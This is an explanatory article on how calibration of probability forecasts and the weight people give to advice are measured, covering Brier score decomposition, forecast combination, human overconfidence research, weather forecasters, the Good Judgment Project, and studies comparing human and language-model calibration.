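# Human judgement of model forecasts: how well calibrated people are, and how they combine a model's forecast with their own

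## How calibration and the use of advice are measured

People increasingly have a machine's probability to consult when they judge something uncertain. Radiology software attaches one to a scan, risk tools give judges one for a defendant, and anyone can ask a language model (an AI system that produces text, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini) how likely an election result is. In most of these settings, a person who already has a view reads the machine's number and then settles on a final one. Researchers study whether people's own probabilities match how often things happen. They also study how far people move towards a model's forecast, whether they move the right distance, and whether discussion with other people or a model improves their probabilities. Many of the methods predate these AI systems. Glenn Brier proposed the usual accuracy score in 1950 for weather forecasts, and Bates and Granger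 published a formula for weighting two forecasts in 1969.

Suppose a person thinks an event is 40% likely, sees that a model gives it 75%, and settles on a final forecast of 50%. Whether 50% is a good answer depends on how often events happen when this person gives them 40%, how often they happen when the model gives them 75%, and how much of what the person knows is already reflected in the model's forecast. Researchers can learn little about these from a single case, even once the outcome is known, because an event with a 40% chance still happens fairly often. They therefore need many forecasts, and measures that apply to the whole set.

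### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. The usual check is a calibration curve, also known as a reliability diagram. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes the procedure. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, then plots the share of events in each bin that happened against the bin's average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on or near the diagonal. For back-and-forth exchanges, a stricter condition called conversation calibration requires each party's forecast to stay calibrated given what the other has just said.

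Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a probability of 0.9, and seven happen, then gives ten others a probability of 0.3, and three happen. The point for 0.3 is on the diagonal, but the point for 0.9 is well below it, at a height of 0.7. The error at 0.9 is an example of over-extremity, which means giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than one's knowledge warrants. A forecaster who does this at both ends has a curve flatter than the diagonal, too low on the right and too high on the left. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models make the opposite error and hedge towards 0.5, often giving something like 0.6 where 0.85 would be right.

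But ten forecasts are a small sample. Even if a forecaster's 0.9 is exactly right, there is still about a 7% chance that seven or fewer of ten such events happen, so a well-made diagram includes a band around the diagonal to show how far points stray by luck. The choice of bins also matters. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram for one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams differed drastically.

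Their remedy is isotonic regression, which *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) also lists as a stable alternative to binning. It assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. The procedure sorts the forecasts and, wherever the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises, merges the neighbours and gives them their average observed frequency. It repeats this until no falls remain, so the data determine the bins. In the European weather centre's forecasts for Niamey, all forecasts between about 0.40 and 0.81 ended up in a single group, in which it rained 48% of the time. People who answer only in round numbers largely avoid the problem with binning, since each number they use can be its own bin.

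### The Brier score and its three parts

A forecaster who says 50% about every one of a set of events, half of which happen, is perfectly calibrated and no use to anybody. A measure of accuracy has to reward telling events apart as well. The most common one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

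Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better, with zero being perfect, and saying 0.5 every time earns 0.25. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* explains that, because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 by saying 0.7, 0.25 by saying 0.9 and 0.30 by saying 1. If the score used absolute differences instead of squares, saying 1 would give this person the best expected score.

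Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, provided that forecasters use a limited set of probabilities:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Let b be the share of all events that happen, and f the share that happen among those given a particular probability p. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the events and is largest, at 0.25, when half of them happen. Resolution is the average of (f − b)², and it measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Reliability is the average of (p − f)², the calibration error, so despite the name, a higher value means worse calibration.

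In the twenty-forecast example, ten events happen, so b is 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.25. The frequency of events in each group differs from b by 0.2, so resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. The 0.9 forecasts differ from their group's frequency by 0.2 and the 0.3 forecasts match theirs, so reliability is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.23.

The same twenty events show how the parts come apart:

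| Forecasts for the two groups | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The person who says 0.5 throughout is calibrated but uninformative. The person who says 1 and 0 knows as much as the one who says 0.7 and 0.3, but overstates it so badly that saying 0.5 every time would have scored better. This also happened in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), where 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. Half the cells were cancerous. At the start, the novices put about 70% of the images on the right side of 50%. Their resolution was between 0.047 and 0.059, and their reliability was about 0.065. Together, these figures imply a Brier score slightly above the 0.25 they would have got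 by saying 0.5 every time. The novices could tell the cells apart to a useful degree, but their estimates were extreme enough to cancel the benefit.

A small reliability figure can also hide a serious error at one end of the scale. Kolassa gives an example of 64 invented forecasts with a Brier score of 0.199 and a reliability of 0.012. About two thirds of that 0.012 comes from eight events that were given a probability of zero, two of which happened. A user who took those zeros literally would have wrongly ruled out both.

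The split is most trustworthy when all the questions are of one kind, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that on mixed questions the parts depend on arbitrary wording. Suppose someone rewords the ten 0.9 questions in the negative, asking "will the minister leave" instead of "will the minister stay". The forecasts become 0.1, and three of the ten events happen. Since 30% of events now happen in both groups, uncertainty drops to 0.21 and resolution drops from 0.04 to zero. Reliability stays at 0.02, and the total is still 0.23. The overall score is therefore safe to compare across forecasters who answered the same questions, but a resolution figure from a tournament on world politics needs more care. Merkle and Hartman address this problem by averaging over the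 possible labellings. They also use a version of the score that adds up the errors on every possible answer, which doubles the result for a yes-or-no question. On that scale a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5.

### Weight of advice

The usual experiment on advice has three steps. A participant makes a first estimate, sees an estimate from an adviser, and gives a final estimate. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, after work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995, and the adviser can be a person, a group or an algorithm, as *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes. The standard measure of what the participant did is the weight of advice:

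weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that their final estimate covers. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. Someone who goes from 40% to 50% after seeing a forecast of 75% has covered 10 of 35 points, a weight of 0.29. That would be typical, since Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the common range of average weights at 0.2 to 0.3.

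The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the ratio's denominator is zero, so cases where the person and adviser agree drop out of the data. When the two are close, small movements produce extreme values. Someone who starts at 74, sees advice of 75 and ends at 77 has a weight of 3, and someone who ends at 73 has a weight of −1. Researchers usually set weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, report that weights outside this range occur in fewer than 5% of cases, so the cut-off rarely changes an average much. However, it hides cases where people moved away from the advice on purpose or had good reason to go past it.

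A weight of zero is also hard to interpret. In the first of their six experiments, Schultze and colleagues had 27 students estimate the distances between European capitals. The advice supposedly came from an earlier participant, but a computer generated it by shifting each student's own first estimate up or down by between 5% and 75%. When the advice was closest, students kept their first estimate about 80% of the time and became more confident in it. They had used the advice as confirmation, but its measured weight was zero. The weight students gave the advice rose steeply as it moved further from their first estimate, then slowly declined. Two studies can therefore report different weights for people who use advice in the same way, because the advice was at different distances from their first estimates.

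Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose estimating the weight by regression over many judgements instead of calculating a ratio for each answer. Most published evidence is still based on the simple ratio.

### How much weight a model deserves

To call an observed weight too low, one needs the right weight to compare it with. For two numerical estimates, of a distance or a price for instance, there is an exact answer under simple assumptions. Let both estimates be unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Let s_h be the typical size of the human's error and s_m that of the model's (strictly, the standard deviations), and let r be the correlation between the errors, which is high when the two tend to be wrong together. If the final estimate puts weight w on the model, its squared error is on average

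w² s_m² + (1 − w)² s_h² + 2w(1 − w) r s_h s_m

and the weight that makes this smallest is

w = (s_h² − r s_h s_m) / (s_h² + s_m² − 2 r s_h s_m)

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) give the formula in this form in *Too similar to combine?* and trace it to Bates and Granger. Suppose the model is twice as accurate as the person, with s_h = 20 and s_m = 10. If their errors are unrelated, the ideal weight on the model's forecast is 0.8. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 8.9, compared with 10 for the model alone, so the person's forecast improves the estimate despite being much less accurate. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the ideal weight is 1.0 and the person should adopt the model's figure.

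At still higher correlations, the ideal weight exceeds 1. The intuition, from Radchenko and colleagues, is that when two estimates tend to miss on the same side and one misses by more, the gap between them is a clue to which way the better one is off, so the best guess lies beyond the better estimate.

If the errors are unrelated and the person gives the model a weight of 0.35, which is similar to the weights people actually use, the final estimate is typically off by 13.5. That is much better than the person's own 20 but still worse than the model alone. An even split, at 11.2, is also worse than the model alone. The final estimate beats the model only if the model's weight exceeds 0.6.

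The same 0.35 looks quite different when the accuracies change:

| Person's error | Model's error | Correlation | Ideal weight on model | Error at ideal weight | Error at weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.7 |

An average weight also doesn't show whether a person compromises between the two estimates or switches from one to the other, and this affects accuracy. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice taking as a choice between declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. Suppose one person adopts the model's figure on 35% of questions, regardless of which estimate is better, and ignores it on the rest. Another moves 35% of the way towards the model's figure every time. Both have the same average weight, but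 if their own typical error is 20, the model's is 10 and the errors are uncorrelated, the first person's final estimates have a typical error of 17.2 and the second's 13.5.

People don't know s_h, s_m and r when they make a decision, so they have to guess the weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues showed in *The forecast combination puzzle* that noise in the weights adds to the error of the combined forecast, often so much that a plain average is more accurate. Suppose the person's typical error is 20 and the model's is 10, and the weight the person gives the model averages the ideal 0.8 but varies randomly from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. This variation raises the typical error of the combined forecast from 8.9 to 10, which is no better than the model alone. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), fifty years of forecasting research have consistently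 found that simple combinations are hard to beat, but combining forecasts based on much the same information helps little, and adding inaccurate ones can do harm. An even split is therefore a sensible default when the person and the model are about equally accurate, but a poor one when the model is much better.

The right weight depends on how much the two forecasts' errors overlap, as well as on their relative accuracy. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106. A mixture of the two still beat the market, so the system deserved some weight, because its errors were partly different from the market's. Combining probabilities is somewhat different from combining estimates of distance, since two forecasts based on separate evidence can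 justify a probability more extreme than either, but the calculation still depends on accuracy and overlap.

### Aversion to algorithms and ordinary discounting

People give low weight to advice from other people, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. A low weight on a model's forecast therefore doesn't by itself show that people distrust machines. To separate distrust of machines from egocentric discounting, researchers have to compare participants who are told that the advice comes from an algorithm with participants who are told that the same numbers come from a person.

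Writers use "algorithm aversion" for two findings that need different evidence. One is that people give a model's forecast less weight than equally good human advice, which can be tested by comparing the weights they give the two sources. The other is that people give the model's forecast less weight than its accuracy deserves. Testing this requires the sizes of the person's and the model's errors and the correlation between them. Algorithm appreciation, giving advice more weight because it is said to come from an algorithm, is the opposite of the first finding but compatible with the second. A person who gives human advice a weight of 0.3 and an equally accurate model 0.45 shows appreciation, but still gives the model too little weight if the ideal weight is 0.8.

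Rebholz (2023) separated the sources in this way, using regression weights, and found that laypeople gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice. Experts gave advice less weight in general and treated the two sources alike, so their reluctance to use the algorithm seems to be ordinary discounting of advice. Whether they were also wrong to discount it depends on how accurate they were relative to the model. A weight of 0.35 on the model's forecast is much too low for someone whose errors are twice the model's, and too high for someone whose errors are half the model's. Judging whether a weight is too low therefore requires measuring the relative accuracy of the person and the model, and how much their errors overlap.

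## Whether people's own probabilities are calibrated

How far a person should move towards a model's forecast depends partly on how good their own probability is. Psychologists have tested people's calibration since the 1950s, mostly with quiz questions, because they can ask hundreds of them in an afternoon and score the answers at once. People are usually too sure of their answers. Critics later showed that the choice of questions accounted for much of this overconfidence. Some professionals who forecast the same kind of event every day are almost perfectly calibrated.

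### Quiz questions and the hard-easy effect

In the usual task, participants read a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. They pick one and state the probability that they picked correctly. The lowest sensible probability is 50%, because a random guess is right half the time. Overconfidence in these studies is the average stated probability minus the percentage of correct answers.

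Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give some typical results. People got about 60% of answers right when they thought they had a 70% chance of being right, and about 75% when they thought they had a 90% chance. When they said they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time.

A chapter of Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments from 1977 in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how often people are right when they are nearly certain. Participants judged which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, such as leukaemia or drowning, and gave odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right only 85 to 90% of the time. A twenty-minute lecture on odds and probabilities did not eliminate this overconfidence.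 In another version, the experimenters offered bets on answers to which participants had given odds of 50 to 1 or better, and 13 of 19 people accepted. Odds of 50 to 1 or better imply an error rate of at most 2%, but these answers were wrong 12% of the time.

The best-known results come from two tasks that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff designed to be nearly impossible. In one, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, with an average confidence of 68%. In the other, people studied reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would be up or down three weeks later. They were right 47% of the time, with an average confidence of 65%. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes a similar task, in which people classified handwriting as European or American. Those who had first studied ten labelled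 samples classified 71% of new samples correctly and were much better calibrated than those who had studied unlabelled samples, who got 51% right.

People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on very easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Confidence fell on harder tests, but by less than half as much as accuracy. The effect also appeared when different people answered the hard and easy questions. When 48 people took a hard test and 45 others took an easy one, their calibration curves were much like those for the hard and easy questions within a mixed test.

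Expertise seems to help calibration mainly by raising the number of correct answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated in their own subject. On questions matched for difficulty, graduate students were only slightly better calibrated than the usual undergraduate volunteers.

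### Overconfidence that comes from the method

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that most of the overconfidence in quiz experiments arises because quiz writers favour questions on which ordinary knowledge misleads. For example, almost everyone wrongly says that New York is farther north than Rome, but few quizzes would ask the same about Berlin and Rome, where ordinary knowledge gives the right answer.

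In their theory, people who don't know an answer look for a cue that usually goes with it. Suppose someone has to say which of two West German cities is larger, and only one has a football team in the top league. At the time, the city with the team was larger in 91% of all such pairs of large cities. A person who has learned this regularity from experience will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident. That confidence is calibrated if the researcher draws pairs at random, but the same person looks overconfident if the researcher favours pairs with surprising answers.

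Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this with 80 students at the University of Konstanz. The students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger. The city questions covered every pair among 25 cities that the researchers drew at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants.

| | General-knowledge questions | Random city pairs |
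|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Correct when 100% confident | 72.4% | 90.8% |

The random pairs were also easier, which alone could explain the difference. The researchers picked 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions and found that overconfidence returned. They took this as evidence that overconfidence depends on how questions are selected rather than on their subject. But choosing pairs that many students got wrong automatically lowers accuracy, so this check can't distinguish misleading questions from merely hard ones. In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a fresh sample of cities, overconfidence on the random pairs was 1.8 or 3.7 points, depending on the response scale, compared with 16.4 or 14.4 points on the general-knowledge questions.

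The students also estimated how many of each block of 50 questions they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge questions, their estimates were only about one answer too low on average. So although their confidence in individual answers averaged 67%, they believed they had got about half of the whole set right. On the random city pairs, they underestimated their score by nine or ten answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a single answer from what they know about cities, and a total score from how they usually do on quizzes.

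Peter Juslin raised the same objection about selected questions. In 2000, Juslin, Winman and Olsson added a statistical criticism of the hard-easy effect. Researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, and they also use accuracy to decide which questions are hard. If people happen to guess badly on some questions, those questions count as hard and show overconfidence, even if nobody's confidence was unreasonable. The scale also starts at 50%, so when people know nothing, any variation in their answers can only raise average confidence. Juslin and colleagues concluded that little of the hard-easy effect remained after correcting for these problems.

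Erev, Wallsten and Budescu had identified a further source of error in 1994. People don't turn a feeling of confidence into a number in exactly the same way each time, and this random variation distorts a calibration curve even when the underlying feeling is accurate. Suppose someone answers 400 questions, with an accurate feeling of 60% confidence on 100 of them, 70% on another 100, 80% on another 100 and 90% on the rest. Half the time this person reports the feeling correctly. A quarter of the time the number comes out ten points too high, and a quarter of the time ten points too low. The answers would then look like this:

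| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 60% |
| 60% | 75 | 63% |
| 70% | 100 | 70% |
| 80% | 100 | 80% |
| 90% | 75 | 87% |
| 100% | 25 | 90% |

The person's noisy reports make them look underconfident at the bottom of the scale and overconfident at the top, because some of the 90s are really 80s reported too high, and all of the 100s are really 90s. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, consider this kind of noise the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. Difficulty affects accuracy directly but noisy confidence reports only loosely, so accuracy changes more than confidence as questions get harder.

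Noise does not explain everything, though. In the example, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so random error has tilted the curve without creating overall overconfidence. The 50% floor can create some overconfidence, but probably not enough to explain the drawings study. If people knew nothing about the drawings, and noise raised half of their answers from 50% to 60%, their average confidence would be 55%, but it was actually 68%.

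Some overconfidence therefore remains after the corrections. Even on randomly drawn city pairs, students who said they were certain were wrong about 9% of the time. Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed this to faulty memory, since people claim certainty when they think they remember the answer itself. Lee Ross and colleagues found overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15% in more than 10,000 predictions that people made about their own and others' behaviour, and these were not trick questions. In 1999, Klayman, Soll and colleagues used methods designed to remove the statistical effects. They found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when people had to give a range. These results suggest that someone combining their own forecast with a model's has more reason to doubt their own 95% or 100% than their own 65%.

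### Why ranges are too narrow

In a range question, a person gives a low and a high figure for something like the length of the Nile, and tries to be 98% sure the truth lies between them. A calibrated person would miss 2% of the time. Plous reports an average miss rate of 32% across nearly 15,000 such judgements. Russo and Schoemaker gave more than 1,000 people ten questions and asked for ranges they were 90% sure of. A calibrated person would miss about one, but most people missed between four and seven.

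Part of the reason may be that people think of too few possibilities. Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed a similar explanation in 2007. In a simplified case, someone estimates the population of an unfamiliar country by remembering five similar countries and giving a range from the smallest population to the largest. If the new country is a typical member of the same group, its population is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth among the six. The range misses if it ranks first or last, which happens a third of the time. With n remembered countries, the miss rate is 2/(n + 1), so the person would need to remember 99 countries to get it down to 2%.

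A small sample does less harm on a two-choice question than on a range. Suppose someone wants to know whether the country has more than 20 million people, and three of the five similar countries do. The answer of 60% may be far off, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high. The ends of a range depend on unusually small and large cases, which a small sample usually leaves out.

A forecasting question about a quantity can often be reworded as a yes-or-no question. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether Brazil's population exceeds 85 million instead of asking what it is. Evidence that people are calibrated on one form doesn't show that they are calibrated on the other.

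### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Weather forecasters are the best-documented exception to overconfidence. In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had labelled with how sure he was of each. Those labelled "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, and those labelled "doubtful" 78.7%.

Early American results were mixed. In 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain for 1,095 twelve-hour periods, and the probabilities were too high over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, since the public minds carrying an umbrella unnecessarily less than getting soaked. In a set of 4,138 rain forecasts from 1962, the probabilities were instead too extreme, meaning too close to 0 or 1. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler again found that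 forecasters overestimated the chance of rain in 7,188 experimental forecasts from Montana and Seattle, published in 1974.

The largest of these early data sets gave much better results. The US Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968, and Lichtenstein and colleagues show calibration curves based on more than 16,800 forecasts each. For the period immediately after the forecast, the curve differed from perfect calibration by an average of 3 percentage points. For the third and most distant period, it differed by 5. Murphy believed that these figures represented forecasters' ability better than the earlier ones because forecasters had more experience with probabilities by then and the data came from their normal work, whereas some of the earlier studies were experiments. Rain forecasts were also almost perfectly calibrated in data that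 Murphy and Winkler published in 1984. Plous plots these forecasts beside physicians' probabilities that patients had pneumonia, most of which were too high.

Expert bridge players also show little or no overconfidence, according to Plous, who lists them with professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters. Gideon Keren studied bridge players' calibration in 1987. In bridge, a pair commits to winning a certain number of tricks, then plays the hand and finds out within minutes whether it has succeeded.

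These groups have the advantage of judging the same kind of event repeatedly, learning the outcome soon afterwards, and having fixed rules for deciding it. Even a small ambiguity in those rules can change how well calibrated forecasts appear. In a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether forecasters meant to count a trace (less than a hundredth of an inch) as rain. The twelve-hour forecasts were well calibrated if traces did not count, and too low if they did.

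Calibration also seems partly specific to the task. In the 1974 study, two forecasters gave probabilities that the next day's high temperature would fall within a fixed distance of their best guess. Their probabilities were consistently too high over 241 judgements, although temperature was as familiar to them as rain. This is a small sample, and other data suggest that forecasters can give well-calibrated temperature ranges. Still, the result suggests that knowing a subject doesn't guarantee calibration on an unfamiliar kind of question.

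None of this shows which advantage matters most, because the groups have all of them at once. People without them can also be well calibrated. Before President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, Fischhoff and Beyth asked 150 Israeli students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes, such as whether he would meet Mao at least once. The students had no training, feedback or special knowledge of foreign affairs. Over 1,921 judgements, their calibration curve stayed close to the diagonal except at 0%, 70% and 100%. But with only 15 events, a few chance outcomes could have changed the curve a lot.

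### A three-year forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project ran a much larger test on world events, recruiting people online between 2011 and 2015 for a tournament funded by the US intelligence community's research agency. *Compromising improves forecasting*, a later analysis of the data, describes the procedure. The agency released questions with a clear deadline, such as whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 31 January 2012. Participants could give a probability and revise it as often as they liked.

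Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed three years of the tournament, in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of events. Forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Both rose at about the same rate as information came in, so people stayed well calibrated as deadlines approached. More information can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, people read a psychological case study in four parts and answered the same questions after each part. They became steadily more confident, but not significantly more accurate. In the tournament, new information was often real evidence about the outcome, and forecasters seem to have given it about the right weight.

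The tournament forecasters were still slightly overconfident, especially in their most confident forecasts, which fits the quiz results on near-certainty. Training reduced the overconfidence. The project also put some participants into teams, which made their forecasts more accurate.

The training consisted of short online modules. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, these taught people to consider how often similar events had happened, using more than one set of comparisons. They also taught people to average the predictions of models, polls and experts, to extend trends over time, and to watch out for overconfidence and the habit of looking only for supporting evidence. Trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained ones each year. That figure measures overall accuracy, so better calibration accounts for only part of the improvement,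 perhaps a small part.

Tournament forecasters were well calibrated even though questions rarely repeated and many outcomes took months to arrive. This complicates the lesson from weather forecasting, because it shows that good calibration doesn't require constant repetition of one task. But the tournament had other advantages. Its questions were precise, forecasters competed to be accurate, and Moore and colleagues used earlier research to design the questions, interactions and method of collecting forecasts to improve accuracy. The participants had also volunteered, and may have cared more about forecasting than most people do. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* similarly concludes from the tournament that experience and incentives affect calibration, and suggests that experts without forecasting training are unlikely to beat large groups of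 practised non-experts. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about the calibration of a doctor or manager who states a probability a few times a year and never checks it.

### What feedback teaches

Warnings alone do little to reduce overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues told half their students that most earlier studies had found people overestimating their knowledge, and asked them to keep this in mind. Their average confidence was indistinguishable from that of the other students. A prize for the best performance didn't help either. Among students who had not been warned, it raised confidence but not accuracy.

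Showing people their own results works better. In 1958, Adams and Adams had 14 people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them their calibration curves after each of five sessions. By the fifth session, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy had fallen by 48%. Among six people who were told nothing about their accuracy, the gap rose by 36%. A later experiment by the same researchers found some transfer between tasks. Eight people received feedback while judging the proportion of blue dots in a pattern, the truth of general statements and the weight of objects they lifted blindfolded. They were then better calibrated on word pairs than eight people who had received no feedback.

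In another study, published in 1962, Oskamp found that calibration feedback and better knowledge can both narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. Undergraduates used personality-test results to judge whether each of 200 hospital patients was there for psychiatric or medical reasons. They judged the same patients again after one of two kinds of training.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
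|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 68% | 68% | 78% | 74% |
| Rules for telling patients apart | 67% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Both groups became better calibrated. The students who received calibration feedback did so by lowering their confidence, and were no better at recognising psychiatric patients. The students who learned simple diagnostic rules became more accurate, which brought their accuracy closer to their existing confidence. Either method can make a person's confidence less misleading, but only the second gives them a more accurate judgement to combine with a model's.

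Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, were pessimistic about feedback. They concluded that few methods reduce overconfidence, and that those that do may simply tell people which way to shift their answers, without improving their sense of how much they know. Because of the hard-easy effect, a general instruction to be less confident helps on hard questions but can make calibration worse on easy ones, where people are often already underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore suggest that people may need to train on hard and easy tasks separately. They also recommend reporting resolution alongside calibration after each session, so that trainees don't become calibrated just by giving the overall frequency every time.

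Feedback must also be based on enough judgements. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of someone who says 20% when 35% would be right, and 80% when 70% would be right. In preliminary simulations, the chance that such a person would appear perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test was as high as 50%. Someone who records 30 personal forecasts can learn that the things they are nearly certain of often turn out false, but not much about the difference between their 60% and 70% forecasts.

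Even regular and unambiguous feedback doesn't always improve calibration. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* followed students who predicted their grade on each of four tests in a course and later learned the result. Those with the lowest grades kept predicting grades that were too high. As in weather forecasting, the task was stable and the results were clear, but each student saw only four outcomes, while a forecaster sees thousands. Students may also have been stating the grade they hoped for.

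### People and language models on the same questions

Few studies have directly compared the calibration of people and language models. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) did so using 243 trivia questions, each a series of clues that start hard and get easier. In live competitions, a moderator read the clues aloud, and a team could interrupt at any point to answer. A correct early answer wins the question, but a wrong one loses points, so good players have to judge after each clue how likely they are to be right. Seventeen teams of experienced trivia players took part, along with three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7b-Instruct).

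The models interrupted with wrong answers more often than people did, and with right answers less often. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more accurate than the bottom three quarters of human players for most of each question, yet those players were better at answering when right and staying silent when wrong. In a separate test with 15 players, people who had the right answer in mind were usually more than 50% likely to interrupt, while the models stayed below 45%. The strongest human teams did far better than the rest.

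Sung and colleagues also scored the stated confidence of these three models and three versions of Llama. GPT-4o did best, with a Brier score of 0.266, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would get.

Two features of the study limit what this result shows. First, the question writers worked with an earlier model, GPT-3.5, and revised their clues until it gave wrong answers almost to the end of the question, while keeping the questions fair to people. This selection probably made the models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues criticised the same kind of selection in studies of people. Second, the human players never stated probabilities. They showed their confidence by when they interrupted, which also depended on their willingness to take risks and on how soon they expected the other team to answer.

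In a May 2026 study, Michael and colleagues tested more models on more kinds of question, but without human participants. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The other six were chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Across all the question sets, the models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, the same hard-easy pattern that people show.

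One of the tests avoids the problem of selected questions. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to guess the person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability, so neither trick questions nor luck with the outcomes can distort the results. On average, the models gave a 34.2% probability of being within one year, when the correct figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% probability of being within 20 years, when the correct figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose by 46 points from the one-year range to the 20-year range, when it should have risen by 82.

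The two types of model differed greatly, which the overall averages don't show. On the life-expectancy test, the reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, close to the 54.2% that would have been correct, while the chat models averaged 66.5% when 52.8% would have been correct. Chat models, like people, also tended to answer in multiples of five, doing so 91% of the time, compared with 61% for reasoning models. All eleven models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these figures may not apply to current models.

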